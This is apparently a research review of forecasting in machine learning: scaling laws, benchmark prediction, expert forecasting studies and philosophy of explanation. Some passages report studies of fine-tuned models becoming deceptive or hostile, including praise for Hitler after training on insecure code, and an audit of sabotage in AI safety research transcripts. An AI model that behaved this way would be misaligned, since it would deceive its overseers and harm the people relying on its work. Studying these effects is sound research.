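Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models have closed half the gap between 0.608, the error from predicting the last score, and the floor of 0.211, which puts the best models' error at about 0.41. Measured from the harder reference of 0.561, that is about 43% of the possible improvement. If the floor were ignored, the best models would seem to remove only a third of the error from predicting the last score. Errors have fallen by about 0.05 per year of model releases. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, but their fitted curve assumes that errors level off at exactly 0.211.

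Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so their study has no such floor. They note that they therefore don't know how well a perfect forecaster could do. An R² of 0.49 could be halfway to the limit or fairly close to it.

Repeating 24 experiments nine times each takes 216 extra runs, which is reasonable if each run uses one chip but infeasible if each takes a month on thousands. But a team can often repeat a small version of its experiment a few times. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that spread. One of the best models rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

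### Predicting what training will do to behavior

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Besides changing the model's score, this can have side effects. For example, training a model on examples with one narrow flaw, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forecasters can predict such misbehavior from the training examples.

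The AlignmentForecastBench benchmark has over 5,000 questions built from 17 models, 32 sets of training examples and 16 kinds of misbehavior. For each question, the forecaster gives a probability, for example the probability that a certain model will become more deceptive after training on 1,000 examples of flattering business advice.

To measure each kind of misbehavior, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one bad answer each. A model answers every question 20 times before the training and 20 times after. The misbehavior has "emerged" if the bad answers become more frequent and the increase is both statistically significant across the 200 questions and larger than harmless training would produce in the same model.

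The second check is needed because, with this many answers, even an increase of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Chen and colleagues also trained each model on six harmless sets of facts, about subjects like astronomy and geography, and measured how much its answers drifted. The threshold is the average drift plus a multiple of its standard deviation, with the multiple chosen so that harmless training crosses the threshold no more than about 5% of the time. For example, if the average drift is 0.2 percentage points, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the multiple is 2, the threshold is 0.8 points, so a rise in bad answers from 3% to 5% counts but a rise to 3.6% doesn't.

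Excluding harmless training, 15% of the cases counted as "emerged" involved an increase of less than one percentage point. A model that picks bad answers from a list more often may not behave worse in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, models usually picked bad multiple-choice answers less often, but there was no clear benefit in long conversations.

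The main test has 426 questions about the five strongest models and sets of examples that the trained forecasters hadn't seen. Misbehavior emerged in 95 of them, or about 22%. A forecaster who always answers "no" would be right 78% of the time without ever giving a warning, so Chen and colleagues report the Brier score and the AUROC instead of plain accuracy. The AUROC measures discrimination in the same way as comparing every dangerous pair of aircraft with every safe one, and guessing scores 0.5.

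Leading models asked directly for a probability had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Chen and colleagues' "decomposed" forecaster, which divides the problem into parts, reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. One model inspects the training examples, and another rates how consistently they push toward each kind of misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers: the rating for the misbehavior in question, the highest rating for any misbehavior, how often this misbehavior emerged in earlier cases, and how often the model gave bad answers before training.

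Always forecasting the base rate of 22.3% gives a Brier score of 0.223 × 0.777 = 0.173, which is harder to beat than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Measured against the base rate, a Brier score of 0.134 gives a skill score of 1 − 0.134 ÷ 0.173, or about 0.23. The table compares this with other forecasts on the same questions.

| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Skill score against the base rate |
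|---|---|---|---|
| Always 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.173 | 0 |
| How often that misbehavior emerged in earlier cases | 0.713 | 0.153 | 0.12 |
| A leading model given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 | −0.19 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 | 0.23 |

The forecaster in the second row uses only a list of how common each misbehavior is, without using the training examples, and it discriminates better than every leading model asked directly. The list alone therefore provides about half of the decomposed forecaster's skill. But it gives the same prediction for every set of examples, so it can't help a developer choose between two sets. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within one kind of misbehavior, the list had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and the decomposed forecaster had one of about 0.79.

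The third row shows discrimination without calibration. The leading model ranked the cases almost as well as the decomposed forecaster, but its probabilities were so far off that always predicting 22.3% would have given a better Brier score. This may be partly because the models were given the rule for "emerged" but not the numerical threshold. Chen and colleagues withheld the threshold because finding it takes six training runs, which someone forecasting in practice wouldn't have done.

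The 426 questions come from only 27 combinations of a model and a set of examples, so the results are less certain than they would be with 426 independent questions. When Chen and colleagues split the data randomly 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### Extending the curve from smaller runs

For the largest training runs, developers already have a forecasting method that doesn't rely on human judgment. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does this on average. As runs get bigger, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers fit a formula for this curve, called a scaling law, to small runs and use it to predict the loss of large ones.

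In a common form of the scaling law, loss has a constant part, because text is never fully predictable, and a part that shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in computing power. Suppose a team does three small runs and gets losses of 3.80, 3.40 and 3.08.

| Computing power (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Drop from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | |
| 10 | 3.40 | 0.40 |
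| 100 | 3.08 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.82 (predicted) | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 (predicted) | 0.20 |

The second drop is 80% of the first, so the next should be 80% of 0.32, or about 0.26, and the one after that about 0.20. If the drops keep shrinking like this, they add up to another 1.28 in total, which means the loss will never go below 1.80. As a formula, with C for computing power,

loss = 1.80 + 2.00 × C^(−0.097).

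Someone who instead expects another drop of 0.32 each time will predict 2.76 and then 2.44, which is over-projection.

Small errors grow when the curve is extended. If chance had made the middle run's loss 3.41 instead of 3.40, the same calculation would predict a loss of 2.80 at ten times the largest run's computing power and 2.56 at a hundred times. The error of 0.01 would grow to about 0.02 in the first prediction and more than 0.05 in the second. Developers therefore fit the curve to many more than three runs.

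### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict

Most people outside a laboratory care about what a model will be able to do rather than its loss. The usual approach is to predict the loss and then convert it into a benchmark score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on this second step and found that scores followed the expected trend closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly unimportant changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

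One reason is how benchmarks are scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, all of which the model must get right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves about 11% of the problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady progress on the steps therefore looks like a sudden leap in the score. Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing a smoother measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), this reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

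The loss also leaves out things that affect the score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on particular tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after the main run, such as training to follow instructions, can change scores considerably, so a curve that uses only the main run's computing power will miss those changes.

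*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, reports that benchmark accuracy follows a simple curve, with no need to predict loss first, if the ratio of training text to model size is fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly describes work in which loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training text stays the same. These results don't really conflict with the 39%, because forecasts seem to work when the large run differs from the small ones only in scale, and to become unreliable when developers also change something else, as they usually do.

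New behaviors are even harder to predict. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so the small runs all score zero and there is no trend to extend. On other tasks, bigger models do worse, or do worse up to a certain size and then better. If performance falls and then recovers, a team whose small runs all come from the decline will predict the wrong direction for larger models.

For misbehavior after fine-tuning, the nearest equivalent to a scaling curve is the effect of the same examples on weaker models. When Chen and colleagues added this information, the AUROC of three leading models rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Behavior in weaker models still leaves a lot unexplained. In Chen and colleagues' training data, up to 40% of the variation in whether misbehavior emerged depended on the particular combination of model and examples.

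### What a person has to add

A researcher who predicts a loss of 2.82 for the next run in the example has only shown that they can extrapolate the curve. Where a scaling law exists, its prediction should be the reference forecast.

To beat the curve, the researcher has to know something that the small runs don't reflect. The training text for the large run may contain more mathematics, or the benchmark's answer key may have errors, so that a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%. Suppose the curve predicts 60% on a benchmark, a researcher who knows about the extra mathematics predicts 66%, and the model scores 68%. The curve's squared error is 64 and the researcher's is 4. One success could be luck, but a researcher who beats the curve repeatedly knows something useful about the runs.

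Wang and colleagues describe a case where a trend from past experiments failed because the setup was different. They used a simple statistical method that predicts a change's effect from the most similar past experiments. The change was a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, so the method predicted that the loss would improve by 0.018. But the new setup, Nanochat, already used Muon, and the variant made the loss worse by 0.036. A language model given the setup's description but no past records predicted that the loss would get worse by 0.035.

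A test for people should include many runs like that one, where something other than size has changed. If each run is just a larger version of the last, people will do best by repeating the curve's prediction, and a researcher who understands the run will score no better than one who doesn't. The tester can show everyone the curve's prediction and ask how far above or below it the result will be.

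## How well researchers forecast experiments

Unlike TasteVal, a few studies have asked people to make the forecasts. The forecasters usually did little better than a simple guess, and sometimes much worse. But the studies were small or had very few questions, and several questions were about results that turned out to be surprising.

### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs of ideas

BrainBench, published in 2024, was an early test comparing people with language models. Luo and colleagues took the abstracts of published neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with different results. The forecaster had to pick the real one. Neuroscientists were right 63% of the time and language models 81%.

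Wen and colleagues consider this task easy because even a small language model scored above 80% after some extra training. Scientists also write their abstracts after seeing the results, so the background and methods may hint at the findings.

In their own study, Wen and colleagues gave people less information. They recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, such as reasoning or making models more efficient. The researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. Each read between 6 and 12 pairs of ideas, with the results left out, predicted which idea in each pair had won on more benchmarks, and wrote down their reasons. They spent an average of 9.1 minutes per pair and received $50, regardless of how many they got right.

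| Forecaster | Correct out of 45 | Percentage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterward | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73%, ignoring the selection |
| Fine-tuned model | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

The majority vote did no better than a coin toss. A majority vote should normally be more accurate than the individual voters, because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If each expert were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of five would be right 68% of the time. So the typical expert was probably close to guessing, or the experts tended to make the same mistakes.

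The 60.0% for the best expert on each topic isn't evidence of skill either, because Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people each judged nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

The experts shared some opinions, but these didn't help them predict results. Each agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the 75.8% agreement among reviewers at a major conference. The majority includes the expert's own vote, so people tossing coins would also agree with it about 69% of the time, but chance wouldn't easily explain the remaining six points. Wen and colleagues report that mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled the experts.

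The model judged seven more pairs correctly than the experts' majority vote did. That lead would be statistically significant only if the experts were right on at most one of the pairs the model got wrong, which is unlikely when both made many mistakes. The conditions also differed. The model could draw on earlier papers, which probably helped it. But it had to judge each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and Wen and colleagues marked it wrong if its two answers disagreed.

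So the model may well be better than the experts, but 45 pairs are too few to establish by how much, or to rule out that the experts have modest skill. A test needs about 190 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses.

Even modest skill at forecasting would be useful, since expert researchers needed an average of 103 hours to try out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used.

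### Were the pairs unusually hard?

The model scored 77% on the full test set but 64.4% on the 45 pairs that the experts saw. If those pairs were a random sample of the full set, the model would score that low only about 4% of the time, so they were probably harder than average. Wen and colleagues also call them challenging. If people found the full set easier by the same margin, their majority vote would be right just over 60% of the time.

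Pairs of published ideas may be harder to judge than everyday choices, because hopeless ideas rarely get into a paper and both ideas in a pair are usually at least respectable. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a researcher spots hopeless ideas, which may be one of the most useful skills in a laboratory. But Wen and colleagues left out ties, which makes the pairs easier than everyday choices in one respect.

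Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, made 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They sorted the pairs by how far apart the results were and set aside 869 for testing. They then trained a small model (8 billion parameters) to pick the winner of each pair. Nobody asked people to predict the winners of these pairs.

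| Gap between the two results | Trained small model | GPT-5, without special training |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 standard deviation | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| About 2 standard deviations | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| About 3 standard deviations | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| All pairs | 77.1% | 61.1% |

The trained model did better on pairs with a wide gap, but GPT-5 did not. The trained model may have learned something specific to leaderboards, such as a preference for newer methods, that showed up most clearly on those pairs. It is therefore unclear whether people would also do better on pairs with a clear winner.

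These percentages also aren't directly comparable with the experts' 48.9%. Like Wen and colleagues, Mule and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and marked inconsistent answers wrong. Under this rule, someone who tossed a coin for every answer would score 25% on average, while someone who guessed once per pair and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%.

The small model did less well on unfamiliar material, scoring 45.7% on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, and 63.4% on the pairs Wen and colleagues had collected. The training and test ideas for the main result came from the same years, so the 77.1% isn't strictly a measure of predicting the future.

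Both studies suggest that the descriptions contain useful information that people miss, though the models had a great deal of practice. Wen and colleagues trained their model on 6,000 earlier pairs labeled only with the winner, and its accuracy rose from 51.4% to 77.0%. A person spending nine minutes on each pair would need about 900 hours. Few researchers get that much feedback on their predictions, and they rarely hear about other people's failed ideas.

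Training on reasons didn't work. Wen and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning for each pair, kept only reasoning that led to the correct answer, and trained the model on that. Its accuracy was then about 48%. They suspect that the model's reasoning was often unsound even when its answer was right, since it had begun close to chance. (What a model's accuracy implies about understanding is a separate question.)

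### A trial that nearly everyone mispredicted

Research teams often need to know how large an effect will be, as well as which option is better. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that collected forecasts of effect size. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Before each task, they estimated how long it would take them with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use the tools.

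The programmers in Becker and colleagues' experiment expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. The 34 economics experts surveyed predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI.

A forecast of no change would have been off by 19 percentage points. The machine-learning experts' average forecast was off by 57, three times as much, so its skill score against "no change" is 1 − 3² = −8. The experts were this far off even though they had read detailed descriptions of the trial and the projects and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

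However, all 88 experts answered the same single question. Their answers are good evidence that they shared a mistaken belief about these tools, but very weak evidence of how often such experts are wrong. Asking more experts wouldn't have helped, because averaging their answers doesn't remove an error that they all make.

The programmers' other forecasts were much better. The correlation between how long they expected a task to take and how long it took was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They could tell which tasks would take longer, but were wrong about how AI would affect the time. Machine-learning researchers could have the same problem. Experiments usually test whether a change will raise or lower a model's score, and a researcher might be wrong about that even if they know roughly what the score will be.

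Using the tools during the trial didn't correct the programmers' belief, and afterward they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Researchers who supervise agents may have a similar difficulty, because they see results only for the experiments the agent chose to run.

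The 19% figure also depends partly on the analysis. The raw difference in average times was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it because tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. The experts were wrong about the direction under either figure.

The answer to such a question can also change quickly. METR (2026) reported in February that programmers from the first trial who joined a later one finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR warns that the true reduction in time could be much larger, because the later trial tended to leave out the programmers and tasks that AI helped most.

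*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed data from the later trial and estimated that AI sped up the programmers by 12% on tasks where they had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. The programmers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much.

By July, Kwa (2026) estimated from the amount of code Anthropic was producing that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa's estimate suggests that a saving of 38% might be realistic, or even too low, for some programmers using newer tools. The experts were still wrong about the trial, which used tools from early 2025, so a forecast about AI should state the date it applies to.

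### Ratings of surprise before publication

In 2025, before publishing their finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. They did this because people often claim after a result that they saw it coming. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the finding, describes the survey in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*. The respondents read a long list of possible results, which included the real ones among other plausible outcomes, and rated how surprising each would be.

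According to Evans, the people surveyed found the results highly surprising, especially the model's mention of Hitler and its hostility to humans. When a commenter later suggested that the main result was to be expected, Evans could point to the survey. Evans called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours and again said that people hadn't expected the result.

Mixing real results with invented ones is a good design because respondents can't tell which ones they are supposed to find surprising. But interpreting the ratings requires comparing the two kinds. If respondents found the invented results as surprising as the real ones, they may have considered every item unlikely. Both of Evans's accounts describe the outcome without numbers, so they don't show whether this happened.

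A surprise rating also isn't a probability and can't be scored like one. Suppose a well-calibrated researcher gives each of 100 strange results a 2% chance. About two will happen, and they will surprise the researcher even though the probabilities were correct. A specific detail such as praise for Hitler would seem unlikely to almost anyone in advance.

Scientists are more likely to run such a survey when they have found something striking, so such surveys will tend to make researchers look worse at prediction than they are. This survey is therefore weak evidence about how well researchers predict ordinary experiments, though it is good evidence that the finding was not obvious.

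One person in the online discussion claimed to have predicted the result. According to thezvi, the prediction was that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. This was correct, but it deserves little credit because so many different results would have fit it.

### Predicting an AI's choices from one's own

A supervisor of AI agents has to predict the agents' choices as well as the results of their experiments. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested how well people predict an AI's choices. In January 2025, 300 members of the American public made nine economic choices, such as how much to bet on a gamble. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average if it were acting for a human user. They earned a small bonus for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

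In one problem, participants could share some of 100 tokens with a stranger, who would receive two tokens for each one they gave. On average they gave 29 and predicted that the AI would give 33, but it gave 64. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's.

He and colleagues express this as a score that is 0 if the average prediction matches people's average choice and 1 if it matches the AI's. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. But the score ignores direction. In one gamble, people bet 32 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet 12. Their prediction scored 0.15, although a prediction of 32 would have been more accurate.

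Participants' predictions also varied with their own choices. In the sharing problem above, someone who gave 10 tokens more than average tended to predict that the AI would give about 5 more. Everyone was predicting the same quantity, the AI's average choice, so these differences can only have been errors. The same pattern appeared in a sharing problem that participants hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

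People who used AI more often didn't predict its choices any better. In a second experiment, He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict what human participants would choose. These forecasters relied on their own choices about as much as the first group had, but their predictions were much more accurate on average. People's own choices are a fairly good guide to what other people will choose, but a worse guide to what a system that chooses differently will do.

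The participants were not AI researchers, and GPT-4o answered without working through the problem first. A newer model might choose more like people do, or differ from them in other ways. The experiment still identifies a mistake a supervisor could easily make. For example, a researcher who would rerun a suspicious result with a new seed may assume that an agent will do the same.

### Human accuracy across the studies

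| Study | Question | Simple reference | People's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Which of two abstracts is real? | 50% correct by guessing | 63% correct |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two ideas did better? | 50% correct by guessing | 49% correct by majority vote |
| Becker and colleagues | How much will AI change working time? | "No change" is off by 19 points | Experts off by 57 or 58 points, programmers by 43 |
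| He and colleagues | What will an AI choose on average? | People's own average choice | 8% to 20% closer to the answer in eight problems, further away in one |

Only the neuroscientists clearly beat the reference, and their question may have been the easiest, because each abstract gave most of the context for its result. The other results are hard to compare because the questions took different forms. Open questions, for example, allow partly correct answers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had three or four researchers predict the main results of each of six safety experiments, including the researcher running it. Weighted by importance, 39.8% of the answers were fully right, 27.6% partly right and 32.6% wrong.

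Lack of time may explain some of the poor results. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues averaged 13 minutes for nine choices and ten predictions, or well under a minute per answer. Nine minutes per pair is longer, but still short compared with the days a researcher might spend planning an experiment. None of these studies varied the time allowed, so they can't show how much extra time would help. In the study by He and colleagues, people who took longer over their predictions relied on their own choices about as much as the others did.

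The choice of questions probably matters more. Wen and colleagues used published ideas that were probably harder than average, and Betley and colleagues asked about a result they already knew to be strange. Most experiments in a research pipeline are more routine, such as small changes to a setup the team has already run many times. People may predict those much better, particularly if they can see the earlier results. Seeing earlier results greatly improved language models' predictions in the study by Wang and colleagues.

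Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that researchers can reliably predict the effect of an unfamiliar change from a written description. They don't provide a general figure for human accuracy, and 49% should not be treated as one. The closest evidence on familiar work comes from the programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Their estimates of their own task times were useful, even though their expectations about AI were wrong.

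## Whether accurate forecasts show understanding

The programmers in METR's trial could tell which of their tasks would take longest, but they thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. So people can predict a result fairly well and still be wrong about one of its causes. Similarly, a researcher who correctly predicts a benchmark score may know what the score depends on, or may only have noticed that the last six runs scored about the same.

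### Understanding as an ability to predict

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that scientists understand a theory if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of molecules moving in all directions can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Someone who can only put numbers into the gas equation will get a more precise answer but does not meet this criterion.

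The learning rate, for example, sets how much each step of training changes a model's adjustable numbers. A researcher who understands training can predict that a rate a hundred times higher will probably make the loss rise sharply, because each step will overshoot, even if they can't predict the loss to two decimal places. By this criterion, correctly predicting the direction and rough size of an effect is better evidence of understanding than predicting an exact figure, which a researcher can sometimes read off a scaling law.

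De Regt notes in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that scientists often gain understanding from theories that are highly unrealistic or even fictional. So he treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to make predictions, which doesn't require the theory to be true. For example, many researchers picture training as a ball rolling down a hilly landscape. The picture is crude, but by this criterion it gives them understanding if they can use it to make correct predictions about the learning rate. A tester can check those predictions without judging the picture. But de Regt offers the criterion as only one way a theory can be intelligible, so failing a prediction test wouldn't prove that someone lacks understanding.

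### Predicting a model's next answer

Researchers who study explanations of AI models have turned a similar idea into a test called simulatability. A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do, particularly after its input changes.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked participants to predict the answers of a language model, which they described as a "robot". Participants read a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the model's answer. They then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Hong and Roth told them to predict what the robot would say, even if they thought that answer was wrong. In a second phase, participants also read the model's explanation of its first answer. The study used 50 questions, with seven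 changed versions of each. Both people and language models doing the same task predicted more accurately with the explanations.

The change to the question matters because someone who has seen the first answer can repeat it. To know when the answer will change, they need some idea of what it depends on.

Comparing the phases also matters because some of a predictor's accuracy comes from what they already knew. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures the gain from explanations in seven domains. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger model predicted better without them. Some of these gains may come from the models declining fewer questions. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the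 weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because questions it declined to answer counted as wrong.

### Hempel, Scriven and the barometer

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued that explanations and predictions have the same logical structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel held that explaining an event means deducing it from particular facts and at least one law of nature. For example, Newton's laws and the masses, present positions and velocities of Mars and the sun imply where Mars will be next month. The deduction is a prediction if an astronomer makes it now and an explanation if they make it afterward.

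The symmetry between explanation and prediction means that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. A tester who infers understanding from a good forecast relies on the second claim, which Hempel left open. One of his examples was measles, which produces small white spots inside the cheeks before the other symptoms. A doctor who sees the spots can predict a fever, but the spots don't explain the fever, because the virus causes both.

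Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also accompanies storms, so someone who knows only that storms follow low readings could forecast well for years. But if an experimenter put the barometer in a sealed case and pumped out some of the air, this person would expect a storm, while someone who knew how barometers work would not.

Even deduction from a true law isn't enough to show understanding. The encyclopedia gives the example of a flagpole, whose height anyone can calculate from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, although the explanation goes only the other way, from the height to the shadow.

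Michael Scriven challenged Hempel's theory with explanations that could not have served as predictions. Paresis, a brain disease, occurs only in people who have had syphilis, but most people with syphilis never develop it. According to Scriven, syphilis explains a patient's paresis, even though a doctor who knew about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis. Hempel replied that by this reasoning, buying a ticket would explain winning the lottery. A full explanation would include whatever distinguishes the few patients who develop paresis, and a doctor who knew that in advance could have predicted it. Scriven also argued that "my knee hit the desk" explains a spilled inkwell without mentioning any law, while Hempel thought the explanation assumes one.

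Hempel's reply about paresis sets a high standard for understanding. A researcher who knows that only three faults can crash a certain kind of run has useful knowledge, even if they can't predict which runs will crash. They seem to understand the crashes partly, rather than not at all. But neither philosopher's argument shows that good forecasts imply understanding, and the barometer is a clear counterexample.

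### Good scores from simple methods

The barometer example matters because such shortcuts seem to be common in practice. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to predict how another model would classify texts, such as which profession it would infer from a short biography. Predictors given neither an explanation nor any examples of the other model's answers still scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently by classifying the texts themselves.

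Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the other model was wrong about half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore score 50%, and one that scored 70% must have matched at least 40% of the other model's mistakes. Some texts probably lead different models to the same mistake. On film reviews, the predictors gave the correct answer nearly every time, so they could have agreed with the other model only about half the time. On a random sample that the other model mostly classified correctly, the same behavior would have scored highly.

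The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to the average score. In one test involving dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth", but both methods had the same average score.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" prevented the predictors from simply solving the task, but it created another shortcut. The best-scoring explanation revealed which label meant "surgeon" without describing how the other model made its decisions. All the predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger predictors might make better use of explanations.

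Simple statistical models can also compete with scientists' forecasts. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, trained models on 131 attempts to repeat published findings in psychology and economics. An attempt counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and 56 did. The models' inputs included the sample size, the size of the original effect, its p-value, and whether the finding concerned one variable or an interaction between two. They didn't include any judgment of whether the idea behind an experiment was plausible.

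The models were right about 70% of the time on findings left out of their training, and 71% of the time in a later test, for which Altmejd and colleagues registered the predictions in advance. Always predicting failure would have been right for 57% of the original 131 findings.

For 55 of the findings, scientists had traded bets on whether the attempt would succeed. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, these markets were right 65.5% of the time. Adding two later market studies brings the total to 76 correct out of 104, or 73%. The traders had the original papers and the plans for the new experiments, so they may have thought hard about the psychology, or they may have just checked the p-value and the number of participants. Their accuracy doesn't show which they did, because a method that ignores the psychology does about as well.

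The best model correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. It was mainly good at spotting weak findings, and mostly lacked the ability to reliably pick out findings that would hold up.

Wen and colleagues' label-trained model is a similar case, since its accuracy doesn't show that it knows why the winning ideas worked.

### The Muon case

Wang and colleagues compare a language model that might know something about causes with a simple nearest-neighbor method, which predicts results from the most similar past changes. With records from the same setup, the nearest-neighbor method's predictions had an average rank correlation of about 0.56 with the actual results. The language model's average was 0.77 with the same records and 0.51 without them. A correlation of about 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a forecaster knows how training works.

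Wang and colleagues also tested predictions across setups. The nearest-neighbor method used records from four pretraining setups to predict the effects of 71 changes in a fifth. The language model in this table had only a description of the fifth setup and its own general knowledge.

| Setup to predict | Nearest-neighbor method, with records from other setups | Language model, without records |
|---|---|---|
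| Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| OLMo3-100M | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Marin | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Nanochat | −0.17 | 0.57 |

On Qwen3, the two methods are nearly impossible to tell apart. On Nanochat, what had worked elsewhere was a worse guide than none. When the nearest-neighbor method picked the three most promising changes out of 16, the best of its picks fell short of the best available change by 0.015 on average, compared with 0.008 for random picks and 0.005 for the language model's. (These figures are in bits per byte, a form of loss.)

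The Muon variant described earlier is an example of how this happened, because Nanochat already used Muon.

| | Change in performance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor prediction | gain of 0.018 | 0.054 |
| Language model's prediction | loss of 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Actual result | loss of 0.036 | |

The nearest-neighbor method's error was too large to be due to chance alone. When Wang and colleagues trained the unchanged Nanochat model with three seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 0.0057, and the method's error was more than nine times that.

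The language model's near-perfect figure, however, must be partly luck. A new seed would typically have moved the result by several times 0.001, and the model's average error across the 71 changes was 0.028. Also, Wang and colleagues chose this case to show how records from other setups can mislead. The direction of the forecast is worth explaining, because the model predicted a loss where the usual trend pointed to a gain.

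The model's prediction may have reflected the fact that a variant of Muon has less to offer a setup that already uses Muon. But a forecaster who expects most changes to a well-tuned setup to do harm would also have predicted a loss. Pessimism alone can't explain the whole Nanochat result, because expecting the same loss from every change wouldn't rank the 71 changes, and the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the real one. Memory is harder to rule out, because Nanochat is a public project and the model's training data may have included reports of similar experiments.

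Wang and colleagues scored only the predicted number, so the result doesn't show which of these explanations is right. A follow-up could ask the model about the same variant in two versions of Nanochat, one with Muon and one with an older procedure. If the forecast is based on why the variant is harmful, the model should predict a worse result with Muon than with the older procedure. If it is based on general pessimism, the predicted loss would be similar in both. If it is based on memory of a published result, the model would have trouble with any version that nobody has written about.

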